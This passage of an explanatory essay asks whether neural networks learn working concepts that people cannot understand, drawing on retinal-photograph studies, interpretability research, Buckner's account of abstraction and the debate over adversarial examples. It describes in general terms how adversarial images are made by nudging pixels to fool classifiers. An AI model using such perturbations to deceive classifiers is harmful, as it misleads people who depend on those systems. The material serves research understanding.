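# Can AI systems learn concepts that work but that people cannot understand?

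## What the question asks and the terms it uses

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by a person. As it learns, it forms its own ways of sorting and describing the data it receives. Some of these match human categories and some do not, and a network can do its task well even when nobody can say what its categories are. Interpretability is the field that tries to explain in human terms what networks compute. One open problem in the field is whether people have just not worked out the unfamiliar categories yet or never could.

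Predicting a person's sex from a photograph of the retina is a clear example. Doctors have examined the retina with instruments since the mid-nineteenth century, but they did not expect a photograph of it to show the patient's sex. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) trained a network on 173,819 retinal photographs from the UK Biobank, a large British health study. The network gave the recorded sex correctly for 86.5% of the Biobank photographs kept out of training. It was right for 78.6% of 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, many of which showed diseased eyes. According to *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025), tests of perception suggest that ophthalmologists do no better than chance at this task.

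In *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (March 2026) still described the features the networks use as elusive, even with heat maps that mark the influential parts of a picture. However, they also took 42 measurements from each photograph (angles of blood vessels, the shape of the optic disc, colours at nine places), and a simple statistical formula using these numbers gave the right sex for 80.4% of people over 40 on the Japanese island of Kumejima. Women's optic discs, for instance, were more oval and their vessels ran closer to the centre of vision, which an eye doctor can learn to see.

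The best-known network for the task, by Poplin and colleagues, has an area under the curve of 0.97. This means that, given one photograph of a man and one of a woman, it ranks the two correctly 97 times in 100. Yamashita and colleagues at one point describe this as labelling 97% of photographs correctly, which is a different measure. The formula and the networks were also used on different people. There is probably still a gap between their performance, and nobody has explained what accounts for it.

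### Networks, representations and directions

A photograph enters a network as a long list of numbers, one for the brightness of each dot in each colour. The network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a fixed function *f*, often one that turns negative sums into zero:

output = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

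The *x*'s are the incoming numbers, the *w*'s are the weights, and *b* is a constant that training adjusts along with the weights. The last layer outputs the answer, which here is the probability that the eye is a woman's.

The weights start out random, so the network's first answers are worthless. Training uses a measure of error called the loss. For every weight, the training program calculates whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, then moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. The program repeats this process, called gradient descent, over many examples. Nobody tells the network to measure vessels or colours. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

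When the trained network processes a photograph, each unit in a layer outputs a number. The list of these numbers is the layer's representation of the photograph. Two numbers can give the position of a point on a sheet of paper, and three can give the position of a point in a room. A list of 500 numbers gives the position of a point in a space with 500 dimensions. Nobody can picture that space, but distance and direction in it are calculated in the same way.

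A concept can be a direction in that space. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, describes how Been Kim and colleagues find such a direction. A researcher collects pictures with and without a basketball, runs them through the network, and records each picture's representation at one layer. A standard statistical method then finds the flat boundary that best separates the two groups of points. The arrow at right angles to this boundary is the concept's direction. If φ is the arrow and *h* is the representation of a new picture, the sum φ₁*h*₁ + φ₂*h*₂ + … measures how strongly the concept is present. With φ = (0.6, 0.8), a picture at (2, 1) scores 2.0 and a picture at (−1, 0.5) scores −0.2. The researcher can also add a multiple of φ to *h*, run the remaining layers, and see whether the network's answer changes.

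Freiesleben points out two weaknesses of the method that matter here. If the basketballs are the only orange things in the collection, the arrow may stand for orange rather than basketballs. And because a person has to supply the sorted examples, the method cannot find a concept that no person has. Barez and colleagues also describe the idea that every concept lies along a straight direction as a useful approximation in some settings, not a universal law.

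A feature is a property of the input that a network computes and uses. This requires more than a pattern of numbers that correlates with the property. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adopt three tests for this from Jacqueline Harding. First, the pattern must carry information about the property. Second, the network must use that information, so that performance drops when a researcher removes it. Third, the pattern must be capable of being wrong, meaning that if a researcher implants it in the representation of another input, the network should mistake that input for one that has the property.

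*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) gives the most practical definition of a concept: a unit of knowledge that helps to solve a task and contains nothing irrelevant. For example, someone who knows what a beak is can use that knowledge to identify birds. Barez and colleagues add that the same unit must appear across different cases and that it need not have a natural description in human terms. If people had to be able to describe a concept for it to count as one, the definition alone would rule out indescribable concepts, without any study of networks. A conceptual framework is a set of concepts that together describe and predict a domain, as force, mass and acceleration do in mechanics.

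### New strategies, new concepts and concepts out of reach

When a machine does something that surprises experts, people may say that it found a new strategy, that it uses a new concept, or that it uses a concept people cannot grasp. These claims differ, but writers often confuse them.

Suppose a delivery firm uses a program to plan its van rounds. The program tries millions of orderings and proposes a round that starts at the far end of town and works back. No driver had ever done this, and it saves forty minutes. The strategy is new, but the program found it using distance, traffic and time of day, which are concepts the drivers already had.

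The firm then trains a network on ten years of records to predict delays. Its engineers find a direction in one layer that splits the streets into two groups, and when they remove it the predictions get worse. The groups don't match any distinction the drivers talk about, such as wide and narrow streets or busy and quiet ones. After some weeks, somebody works out that the streets scoring high on this direction are those where a parked van blocks the neighbours' only way out, so the driver has to keep coming back to move it. The network had a concept that the drivers lacked, but a driver who hears the explanation can sort the streets herself the same afternoon. To show that she couldn't have understood the concept, the firm would have needed a reason to think that no explanation, however long or patient, could have worked, and a few weeks without an explanation doesn't provide one.

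Schut and colleagues list three possible sources of superhuman ability in AI systems: computing power, new reasoning over knowledge that people already have, and knowledge that people do not have. Only the last requires a new concept. Freiesleben gives the example of a network that tells sweaters from shoes by a texture typical of sweaters. People do not rely on that texture, but they can understand a description of it. In *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues separate ideas that people were unlikely to think of but understand once someone states them from distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. They are interested only in the second kind, and they concede that whether trained models contain any is an empirical question.

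### Success without understanding, and how far understanding fails

Pragmatic success is success at prediction, play, design or proof, judged by results rather than by whether anyone understands them. A driver who follows her satnav through an unfamiliar city and arrives on time has succeeded in this sense. Such success is always relative to a set of conditions. Within the Moorfields photographs, the network of Korot and colleagues was right for 85.4% of eyes with a healthy fovea (the spot of sharpest vision) but only 69.4% of eyes with disease there.

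Understanding can fail to varying degrees. A result or a concept is unexplained when nobody has yet described it in human terms. For example, a family may know that their old car starts on cold mornings only if someone switches the headlights on first, without knowing why. A good mechanic might find out in a few hours.

Something is unsurveyable when a person can follow every step but nobody can take in the whole. A concept could be unsurveyable too. For example, a layer of 100 units, each either on or off, has about 10³⁰ possible states, and one way to define a concept over that layer is to list the states that count as instances. The list would be finite and each entry clear, but it would be too long for anyone to read. Pierucci and colleagues make this argument for real networks, whose numbers have limited precision, but they also caution that most such lists are arbitrary and correspond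 to nothing that a network uses. The argument therefore shows that unsurveyable concepts are possible, but not that training produces them.

A concept is untranslatable if no amount of effort could put it into human terms. Everyday examples are hard to find. The closest may be the look of red to someone blind from birth, but that is an experience, not a unit of knowledge, and a blind person can sort red things from green with a colour meter. A concept can lack its own word in a language and still be translatable. Russian has separate everyday words for light blue and dark blue, and English speakers make the same distinction by adding "light" or "dark" to "blue".

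If people have long failed to understand something, that shows only that it is unexplained. Calling it untranslatable means that no attempt to explain it could ever succeed, which past failures cannot establish without further argument.

Whether people can understand a concept depends on who is trying, when, and with what tools, so a claim that they cannot is incomplete unless it specifies all three. Freiesleben counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. He notes that "smartphone" was not a human concept a hundred years ago, and that the hunters of 100,000 years ago probably had rich frameworks that nobody now understands. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) describes a small network that had learned modular arithmetic, the kind that a clock face uses, in which 9 plus 5 makes 2. Researchers took the trained network apart and found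 out how it worked, but only people who knew the mathematics could understand its workings. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue more generally that a good explanation depends on the concepts its audience starts with and on what the audience wants to do with it. They also allow for the use of memory devices and other cognitive tools.

### What people represent and what machines represent

Been Kim and her co-authors describe two overlapping sets, H for what humans represent and M for what a machine represents. Part of H lies outside M. They write the part of M outside H, which only the machine represents, as M − H. Schut and colleagues used this picture to look for chess concepts that the program AlphaZero had and grandmasters lacked. They hypothesized that M − H exists and that people can learn from it.

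Schut and colleagues count new connections between familiar concepts as part of M − H, so something found there is not necessarily a new concept. M − H can also change when the network does not. When the drivers learn about the blocked streets, H grows and M − H shrinks. Pierucci and colleagues instead draw H wholly inside M, because they use H only for those of a model's representations that people can adequately interpret. Their diagram leaves out human knowledge that the model lacks.

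Alien concepts are an even smaller set. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define them as machine concepts that lie outside the human set and are "effectively untranslatable" into human terms. In their diagram, these concepts also causally affect what the model computes. This excludes patterns that no one can describe but that make no difference to the output, as well as concepts that people lack today but could acquire with effort or a good explanation. They conjecture, without argument, that there are few or no important alien concepts.

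Any system that seems to hold such a concept raises three questions. Does the concept work, and under what conditions? Is it non-human, or is it a familiar concept in an unfamiliar form, a clever use of familiar concepts, or an accident of the data? Are people unable to understand it, or have they just not understood it yet?

The retinal photographs show that these questions can have different answers. The networks work, though less well on diseased eyes. The Moorfields photographs came from a different camera model, so the signal is unlikely to be a quirk of one machine. Part of the signal consists of vessel positions and colours that doctors can measure, and the rest is unexplained. Korot and colleagues suspect that it may stay that way, because the network combines more fine variations between pixels than any person could. If they are right, the concept is unsurveyable but not alien. However,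 the 42 measurements have already recovered a fair share of the information that specialists once thought was absent from the photographs.

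## How a neural network forms abstract features

A neural network that finds chairs in photographs takes in pixels and outputs a category. Philosophers use the word "abstraction" for the step from particular cases to a category. Cameron Buckner's *Empiricism without Magic* (2018) argues that networks take this step through "transformational abstraction", in which they turn their input, layer by layer, into formats that tolerate more and more irrelevant variation. Buckner wrote about convolutional networks, which are used mostly for images, and he meant his account to solve two problems that have troubled philosophers since Locke and Hume.

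### Two old problems about general ideas

John Locke held that all ideas come from experience, but experience supplies only particular triangles, each with its own size and angles. In 1690 he wrote that the general idea of a triangle must be neither equilateral nor scalene nor any other special kind, but "all and none of these at once". George Berkeley mocked this, objecting that nobody can picture a triangle whose sides are both equal and unequal, and that children can talk without first combining countless inconsistencies. Still, Locke had found a real difficulty in explaining how someone who has seen only particular triangles forms an idea that covers them all.

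Berkeley and David Hume tried to do without general ideas. They thought that a pupil who proves something about all triangles thinks of one triangle and avoids relying on its particular features, such as being tall and thin. But then something has to supply a suitable example, and a different one if the first is misleading. Hume attributed this to "a kind of magical faculty in the soul", which he thought nobody could explain.

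Buckner sorts the older accounts of abstraction into three families. Abstraction as subtraction, which he finds in Locke, drops what differs between examples and keeps what they share. Abstraction as representation, the view of Berkeley and Hume, lets one example stand for the whole class. Abstraction as invariance keeps whatever stays the same through a set of changes, such as the number of coins in a purse when someone counts them in a different order.

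None of these works well for chairs. No single feature belongs to every chair and to nothing else, so there is no perfect invariant to find. Subtraction requires identifying what two chairs share, but a system that receives only brightness values can't start from legs and seats, or even from lines and angles, because those are already abstractions.

### Unfolding the categories

An object's position, size and pose can change how it looks in a photograph without changing what it is. Computer vision researchers call such differences nuisance variation. A photograph of a kitchen chair from above shares few pixels with one of the same chair from the front, and may have more in common with a photograph of a small table.

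Buckner calls the space of representations a similarity space, because the distance between two points in it measures how similarly the system treats two photographs. Photographs of chairs occupy a region, which he calls a category manifold. In the space of raw dots, the regions for chairs, tables and dogs are tangled together. The neuroscientists James DiCarlo, Davide Zoccolan and Nicole Rust compare them to sheets of paper crumpled into a ball. Each layer of the network moves the points for different views of chairs closer together and farther from the points for tables. Once the sheets are flat enough, the last layer can separate chairs from everything else with a flat boundary.

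The network only has to make its representations of chairs closer to one another than to its representations of tables, not identical. Abstraction is therefore a matter of degree. Buckner defines one format as more abstract than another, for a given range of tasks, if it tolerates more of the nuisance variation that interferes with those tasks.

On this account, Locke's general triangle is a whole region of the space. Equilateral triangles lie in one part and scalene triangles in another, so the region includes both kinds without requiring any one triangle to be both.

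### An edge detector in six numbers

Convolutional networks do the unfolding by repeating three operations many times. A row of six dots, each either 0 for dark or 1 for bright, is enough to show how these operations work.

Convolution slides a small filter along the row and does the same calculation at every position. The filter [−1, 1] multiplies the left of two neighbouring dots by −1 and the right by 1, and adds the results. It gives 1 where dark turns to bright and 0 where nothing changes. The rectifier, or ReLU, replaces every negative number with 0. Max pooling then keeps the largest number and discards the rest.

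| Row of dots | After the filter | After the rectifier | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0,0,1,1,1,1] | [0,1,0,0,0] | [0,1,0,0,0] | 1 |
| [0,0,0,0,1,1] | [0,0,0,1,0] | [0,0,0,1,0] | 1 |
| [1,1,1,1,1,1] | [0,0,0,0,0] | [0,0,0,0,0] | 0 |
| [1,1,1,0,0,0] | [0,0,−1,0,0] | [0,0,0,0,0] | 0 |

The top two rows have an edge in different places. Before processing, the top row differs from the second row in two positions and from the all-bright row in two positions, so it is as close to a row without an edge as to the other row with one. After processing, the top two rows both score 1, and the all-bright row has a different score. The bottom row also has an edge, but this filter doesn't detect it because the edge runs from bright to dark.

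Suppose the task is to detect edges of either sort. The rows [0,0,1,1,1,1] and [1,1,0,0,0,0] should count, and the all-dark and all-bright rows should not. The midpoint of the two rows with edges has ½ in every position, and so does the midpoint of the two uniform rows. A flat boundary that separated the two categories would also separate these midpoints, because the midpoint of two points on one side of a flat boundary lies on that side too. But the midpoints are the same point, so no such boundary exists, and the categories are tangled in the strict sense.

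A second filter, [1, −1], responds where bright turns to dark. With both filters, the rectifier and a maximum over all the results, the two rows with edges score 1 and the two flat rows score 0, so any cut-off between 0 and 1 separates them. The filters alone would not be enough. When a layer only multiplies and adds, a point halfway between two inputs ends up halfway between their outputs, so the tangle would remain after any number of such layers. Removing it requires a step such as the rectifier or the maximum.

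A real network pools over small neighbourhoods, not the whole row, and loses a little information about position at each stage. Later layers run new filters over the pooled results and combine edges into angles and angles into shapes. The design is also efficient. Connecting each of six dots to each of five outputs would take 30 weights, whereas the filter uses the same two weights everywhere. For large photographs, Buckner cites a calculation in which convolution detects edges about 60,000 times more efficiently than an older three-layer network. An older network with unlimited units could in principle approximate the same function, but he doubts that anyone could train one to do so.

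A person chose the filters in this example, but in a real network gradient descent sets the numbers in them. Chairs were the hardest of the 20 categories in a standard collection of cluttered photographs, and when Buckner wrote, the best networks found them 50 to 70% of the time.

### From the category back to an example

Solving Hume's problem requires going in the other direction, from the category to a suitable example. A network that has unfolded the sheets might fold them again to recover a particular chair, with its own size and pose.

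Pooling is the obstacle because it discards information. In the six-dot example, anyone who has the list before pooling, [0,1,0,0,0], can locate the edge and redraw the row, but the final score of 1 is not enough to do this. Large networks keep more of this information than the example suggests. Buckner reports that Hong and colleagues (2016) found the most accessible information about nuisance properties in the deepest layers of image networks. Engineers fill the remaining gaps with general assumptions, for instance that neighbouring dots tend to have similar contrast, or they add layers and train them to generate pictures. In 2015 Dosovitskiy and colleagues built a network that drew chairs in a range of poses. It also drew chairs that nobody had designed, partway between two existing models.

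Buckner concludes that nothing mysterious is needed to get from a category to an example of it. This may overstate what his solution explains. *Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver*, a commentary written for a 2024 discussion of Buckner's later book, points out that a network's ability to draw a bell on request does not explain why hearing a bell makes someone think of food. The philosopher Jerry Fodor had challenged Hume on this same kind of association.

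Reasoning also needs representative examples. A network that has seen only four-legged chairs will probably keep drawing them, and it won't produce a beanbag chair, which would disprove "all chairs have legs". Similarly, mathematicians thought for centuries that Euclid's principles of geometry had to be true, because nobody had come up with a consistent geometry that violated them.

### Whether the features have to be non-human

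According to Buckner, people cannot examine the transformed categories through introspection and should not expect their structure to be familiar or easy to understand. He suggests that the closest thing to a picture of one might be Picasso's *L'Aficionado* (1912), a jumble of bullfighting motifs that does not resemble any particular bullfighting fan.

Buckner is describing brains as well as machines. A man recognises his aunt from behind at a bus stop and cannot say how he did it. He has no access to the processing in his visual cortex, yet the category is as human as any other. So our inability to look inside and read off a feature is no evidence that the feature is non-human.

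Training gives a better reason to expect unfamiliar features, because the loss measures only errors on the task. Suppose engineers train a small network on the two rows with a dark-to-bright edge, labelled 1, and the all-dark row, labelled 0. The filter [−1, 1] classifies all three correctly. So does the filter [0, 1], which copies the right-hand dot of each pair and so detects whether any of those dots is bright. The loss is zero with either filter, so it does not favour the edge detector. An all-bright row would distinguish the filters, because the edge filter scores it 0 and the other scores it 1, but the training examples do not include one. Which feature the network learns depends on its starting weights and the examples, not on whether people would find the feature natural.

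That shows only that features may be non-human. Both filters in the example compute something that a child could understand, and several things push real networks towards human categories. People usually supply the labels. Cameras and eyes face the same nuisance variation. The layout of convolutional networks even goes back to experiments on cats, in which David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found some cells that responded to an edge in one place and others that responded to it across a range of places. (Later work showed that these cells are not wired as the two men supposed, so the resemblance is looser than it once seemed.)

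Buckner collects mixed evidence on how closely neural networks resemble people. Networks and people find roughly the same categories hard to learn. Like children, the networks sort objects by shape before colour, and features in their deep layers correlate with activity in the late stages of the primate visual system. But when Rajalingham and colleagues (2018) compared errors picture by picture, rhesus monkeys' errors predicted human performance better than the networks' errors did. Changes to an image that are too slight for a person to notice can also change a network's answer. These comparisons used networks from before 2019, and they suggest that networks resemble people more closely on broad categories than on single images.

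The mechanism therefore does not show how many of a network's features are foreign to people. Researchers can find out only by examining particular networks. As Freiesleben points out, Buckner did not claim in 2018 that networks learn human concepts or that a single unit stores each abstraction, though he later argued that studying predictive features unknown to people could shed light on which categories are natural.

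### Similarity classes or concepts

At the start of the twentieth century, Edmund Husserl raised a deeper objection against Locke's tradition, arguing that this kind of abstraction doesn't yield concepts at all. A red triangle is like a red square in colour and like a green triangle in shape. To group things by likeness, we therefore have to choose which respect matters, and choosing colour already uses the concept that the grouping was supposed to produce. If some further likeness determines the respect instead, the same question arises about that likeness, and so on without end.

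Fodor made the related point in 1998 that similar content presupposes identical content, so similarity cannot explain identity. If pooling works by keeping similarities and dropping differences, this objection also applies to convolutional networks. They would form a class of triangle-like things but never the concept of a triangle. The difference matters for logic because "all triangles have three sides" and "this is a triangle" imply that this has three sides only if "triangle" means exactly the same thing both times.

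The charge of circularity seems answerable, because a network does not need a concept of what two rows have in common in order to detect it. The filter [−1, 1] responds to the edge in both rows, and gradient descent can arrive at that filter by reducing errors. A critic may reply that the people who labelled the rows already had the concept of an edge and passed it on through their labels. That objection is fair for labelled photographs, but much less convincing for a program that learns a game only from wins and losses.

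The objection about logic is harder to answer, and Buckner mostly avoids it by claiming less. He tries to explain subjective category representations, or how one system sorts what it encounters. He doesn't try to explain concepts in the logician Gottlob Frege's sense, which people share and which have objective standards of correct use. He also leaves open whether a convolutional network without extra components could detect properties such as number or logical validity. His narrower claim withstands the objection but explains little about reasoning.

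Anyone who fully accepts Husserl's argument should conclude that these networks have no concepts, and therefore none that people cannot understand. The puzzle remains, though, because a similarity class could also work well without anyone understanding it. Schut and colleagues define a concept by its use in solving a task, not by its place in logical inference, so a network's way of sorting can count as one.

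### How far the account reaches transformers

Most current language models are transformers, and the edge detector is a poor guide to how they work in detail. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token has its own list of numbers. In every layer, an operation called attention updates each token's list with a weighted mixture of the others, using weights that the network computes anew for each text. The standard design for text does not use small sliding filters or a pooling step that keeps only the largest response.

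The general idea may still apply. In *Moderate Empiricism and Machine Learning*, the opening chapter of his book *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, Buckner (2023) proposes that simple concepts come from systematic, general-purpose transformations of sensory input. On this view, convolution is one of several such transformations. It treats a pattern the same way wherever the pattern occurs. Attention treats tokens the same way in whatever order they arrive, unless engineers add information about position. Buckner now speaks of "conceptions" as well as concepts, to stress that two systems can represent the same category differently. In their *Review of Cameron J. Buckner's From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, Bruce Rushing and Daniel Herrmann (2025) object that he never states his theory formally, which makes it hard to test. For the same reason, it can't be used to predict which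 features a particular transformer will form.

Experiments give more direct support. *Emergence and Function of Abstract Representations in Self-Supervised Transformers* (2023) reports that tokens which look different but share an aspect of meaning converge on a common region with few dimensions. When the researchers swapped one such abstraction for another, the model's output changed as they had predicted, which showed that the model was using the abstractions. Buckner describes a related finding by researchers at Anthropic. If B followed A earlier in a text, some attention components predict B when A appears again. They can also do this when the new A only resembles the old one, and they take part in translation. The researchers suggested that earlier layers may already have put an English word and its French equivalent in the same place, in which case the choice of language is the nuisance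 variation.

*How are linear representations learned?* (2026) measures abstraction by whether a concept's direction generalises to new cases. Abstraction rises from layer to layer in transformers and between two successive visual areas in macaque brains, as Buckner's account would suggest. Many transformers use GELU, a smooth relative of the rectifier. The researchers removed it from the block just before the layer they were measuring, so that numbers passed through unchanged. For shapes, abstraction stayed the same or improved in every layer, and it improved for all 18 of the bilingual concepts they tested. This suggests that GELU can locally reduce abstraction, whereas in Buckner's account pooling, also a non-linear step, produces the tolerance. But the researchers altered one block at a time in a network that had learned with all its non-linear steps in place, so the result does not show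 that a transformer could do without them.

A network can also learn to ignore differences that matter. *Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver* describes tests of CLIP, a 2021 model that matches pictures with captions. CLIP scored above 92% on phrases such as "red cube", but 0% on relations such as "cube behind cylinder" in combinations held back from training. Newer models may well do better, so the result is evidence about CLIP and not about transformers in general. One plausible explanation is that a caption's words, in any order, are usually enough to pick out the right picture. If so, training did little to make CLIP distinguish "cube behind cylinder" from "cylinder behind cube", and CLIP learned to ignore word order along with differences that are irrelevant.

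## Image classifiers that use patterns people cannot see

CLIP seems to have learned to ignore a difference that people notice at once, but image classifiers can also react to differences that people cannot see. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues added a faint pattern of dots to a photograph of a panda. The two pictures look identical to a person, but the network labelled the new one a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Researchers call such a picture an adversarial example.

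People usually make adversarial examples by applying gradient descent to the picture instead of the network's weights. At each step, a program changes every pixel slightly to bring the network's answer closer to a chosen wrong one, such as "gibbon", while keeping the total change within a small limit.

Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, recounts that researchers first thought these mistakes were quirks of individual networks. A large network can overfit, meaning that it memorises accidental details of its training photographs, and an attacker might be exploiting those details. But a picture made to fool one network often fools others with different designs, and they tend to give it the same wrong label. To explain this, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the faint patterns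 occur in ordinary photographs of each class, and that a network that uses them is right more often.

### Useful features and robust features

The definitions of Ilyas and colleagues cover a task with two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1. A feature is any function *f* that turns a picture *x* into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over all the pictures. It is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

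E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] ≥ ρ

where E stands for the average over the pictures. In other words, the number tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. Now let an opponent make the worst change δ to each picture from a set Δ of permitted changes. A useful feature is γ-robustly useful if

E[ min *y* · *f*(*x* + δ) ] ≥ γ

where "min" means the lowest value that any δ in Δ can produce. A useful, non-robust feature is one that passes the first test but fails the second for every γ from zero upwards.

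In a hypothetical set of grey pictures, each picture has 10,000 dots and a label of +1 or −1. The value of each dot is 0.05 times the label, plus its own random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single dot barely helps predict the label, because its sign matches the label only about 52% of the time. Averaging all the dots keeps the 0.05 but reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 1/√10,000, or 0.01. The average therefore typically lies about five standard deviations from zero on the correct side, and its sign is wrong for roughly 3 pictures in 10 million.

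An opponent now shifts every dot by 0.1 against the label. This is a tenth of the noise already in each dot, so the picture looks much the same. But the average moves from 0.05 to −0.05, so the feature is now wrong as often as it used to be right. Its correlation with the label, the measure used in the definitions, goes from 0.98 to −0.98. Ordinary training doesn't penalize a network for using such a feature.

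These definitions don't refer to people. Human perception matters only when researchers choose Δ, which they usually limit to changes too small for people to notice. The feature in the example is average brightness, which anyone can understand. It would be harder to find if half the dots, chosen at random but the same in every image, carried the label with the opposite sign, because average brightness would then reveal nothing about the label. Someone with the list of 10,000 plus and minus signs could still flip the dots back and take the average, but nobody could take in the whole list. A non-robust feature can therefore be easy to understand or impossible for anyone to take in, and the same mathematics describes both cases.

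### Training on photographs that look mislabelled

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real photographs contain such features by building training sets in which only the faint patterns matched the labels. They first trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. For each photograph, they chose a target class and altered the pixels, within a small limit, to make the network assign the photograph to that class. They then labeled the altered photograph with the target class.

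In one version, the researchers chose the targets at random. In the other, they shifted every class by one, so a person looking through the set sees clear photographs of birds all labelled "cat" and deer all labelled "dog". They trained new networks on these sets alone and tested them on ordinary photographs with correct labels. They did the same with nine groups of animals from ImageNet, a larger collection.

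| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on ImageNet animals |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, labels moved by one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10 and about 11% on the animals. For the sets with moved labels, the baseline should be even lower, because a network that learned from the visible content of those photographs would call every bird a cat and score close to zero.

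The second network recognised many ordinary cats after training on the pattern that pushed the original network towards "cat", so at least some of what the alteration added must also occur in ordinary photographs of cats. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the patterns are noise. If the original network had only memorised accidents of its training photographs, the pattern would reflect those accidents. New photographs of cats would not contain it, and training on it would not have helped the second network recognise them.

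Comparing ordinary and robust training also gives a rough idea of how much the patterns contribute to accuracy. In robust training, a program attacks each photograph before the network learns from it, so features that an attack can reverse no longer help the network classify. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network scored 95.3% on clean photographs and 0% under attack, while a robustly trained one scored 90.8% and 70.9%. Giving up fragile features therefore lowered accuracy on clean photographs by about four and a half percentage points. This may overstate their contribution, because robust training probably needs more data to reach the same accuracy. A classifier can work using only these patterns, but most of the information they provide about a photograph is also available from features that survive an attack.

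### Leaks, accidents and inherited mistakes

The online journal *Distill* invited other researchers to test these findings. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, who had both been sceptical, each replicated the experiment with mislabelled photographs. No attempt at replication failed, but researchers disagreed about what the result meant.

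The alterations might have added faint traces of ordinary, visible features to the images. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested for this by training a simple classifier that could use only robust features. With the random labels it reached 23.5% on ordinary photographs, well above guessing, so some of the success in that version comes from these traces. With the moved labels it reached only 6.8%, below guessing. The 43.7% from the moved labels is therefore the more reliable figure, though it is lower.

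Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples are accidents. He searched for changes that would fool one network but not ten others of the same design with different starting weights. These changes fooled the target network 99.3% of the time and a freshly trained network 1.7% of the time, while changes found in the standard way fooled the fresh network 82.5% of the time. He then repeated the experiment with moved labels. A network trained on his altered photographs scored 2.8% on ordinary ones, compared with 33.2% for a network trained on standard alterations. Fooling a network therefore does not show that a faint pattern is useful, because that depends on how the attacker searched for it.

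Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that they meant to show that useful fragile features also exist, not to rule out accidents. They add that Nakkiran's changes neither worked on other networks nor taught a new network anything useful, which supports their claim that these two effects occur together.

Nakkiran also calls the formal definition vacuous, because for any robust feature someone can invent a fragile one that agrees with it on every real photograph. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) gives concrete examples of this kind of problem. Goh examined simple features for telling trucks from frogs and found none that was both useful and fragile by itself, but he could build such features in two ways. An "ensemble" adds up many weak, fragile features that are largely unrelated, as the average of 10,000 dots does. A "containment"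 mixes a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. For example, a shape detector's reading might also jump in response to an irrelevant speckle. An opponent could then reverse the reading by changing the speckle, even though all the useful information comes from the shape.

Only an ensemble would contain information that people miss. Containments satisfy the definition, but they cannot explain the result of the experiment with moved labels. If the original network relied on a containment, the attack would flip the speckle and leave the bird's shape unchanged. The new network would then learn to associate that shape with "cat" and would fail on ordinary birds.

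*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) reports a similar result with unaltered photographs. Wallace trained a network briefly, until it was right about 63% of the time, and kept only the 18,768 training photographs that it got wrong, labelled with its wrong answers. A new network trained on these photographs scored 49.7% on the ordinary test. Wallace concluded that the labels pass on what the first network had learned. Ilyas and his co-authors agree, and add that the labels do this by passing on features. If a network associates green backgrounds with frogs, it will label a horse on grass a frog, and a second network can learn from that mistake to associate green with frogs.

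Both descriptions seem correct, and together they narrow what the original experiment proves. People can see a green background, so learning from mislabelled pictures does not by itself show that a feature is invisible. Ilyas and colleagues' evidence for invisibility comes from their strict limit on the size of the changes.

### How foreign and how useful the patterns are

People may have more access to these patterns than the panda example suggests. Buckner describes experiments by Zhou and Firestone (2019) with pictures that look like nonsense to people but that networks label confidently. When asked which label a computer would choose, people did better than chance on most of the pictures. Zhou and Firestone suggest that the networks capture what things look like to people but cannot distinguish that from what the things are. The pictures had clearly visible features, so the result is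 little evidence about changes that nobody can detect. Buckner also describes an experiment by Elsayed and colleagues (2018) that comes closer to testing such changes. They altered photographs slightly, for instance to make a cat more dog-like to a network, and people who saw the photographs only briefly often made the same mistake as the network.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that fragile features rely on the same underlying patterns as robust ones. If so, many fragile features may be faint versions of things people already recognise. Freiesleben cites research suggesting that networks rely more on complex textures than on shape, and more on local shape than on the outline of the whole object. He nevertheless suspects that, for prediction alone, there are many more useful concepts that people do not use than ones they do.

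In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) question whether the patterns are generally useful. They point out that a meaningless mark stamped on every picture of a cat would also help a classifier, so usefulness for one task is little evidence of general usefulness. They built sets of pictures containing mainly robust or mainly non-robust features and trained networks on them in four ways. One was ordinary classification. The other three trained networks without labels, by having them match altered copies of the same picture, fill in hidden parts, or remove added noise. The researchers then measured how well a simple classifier performed using what each network had learned.

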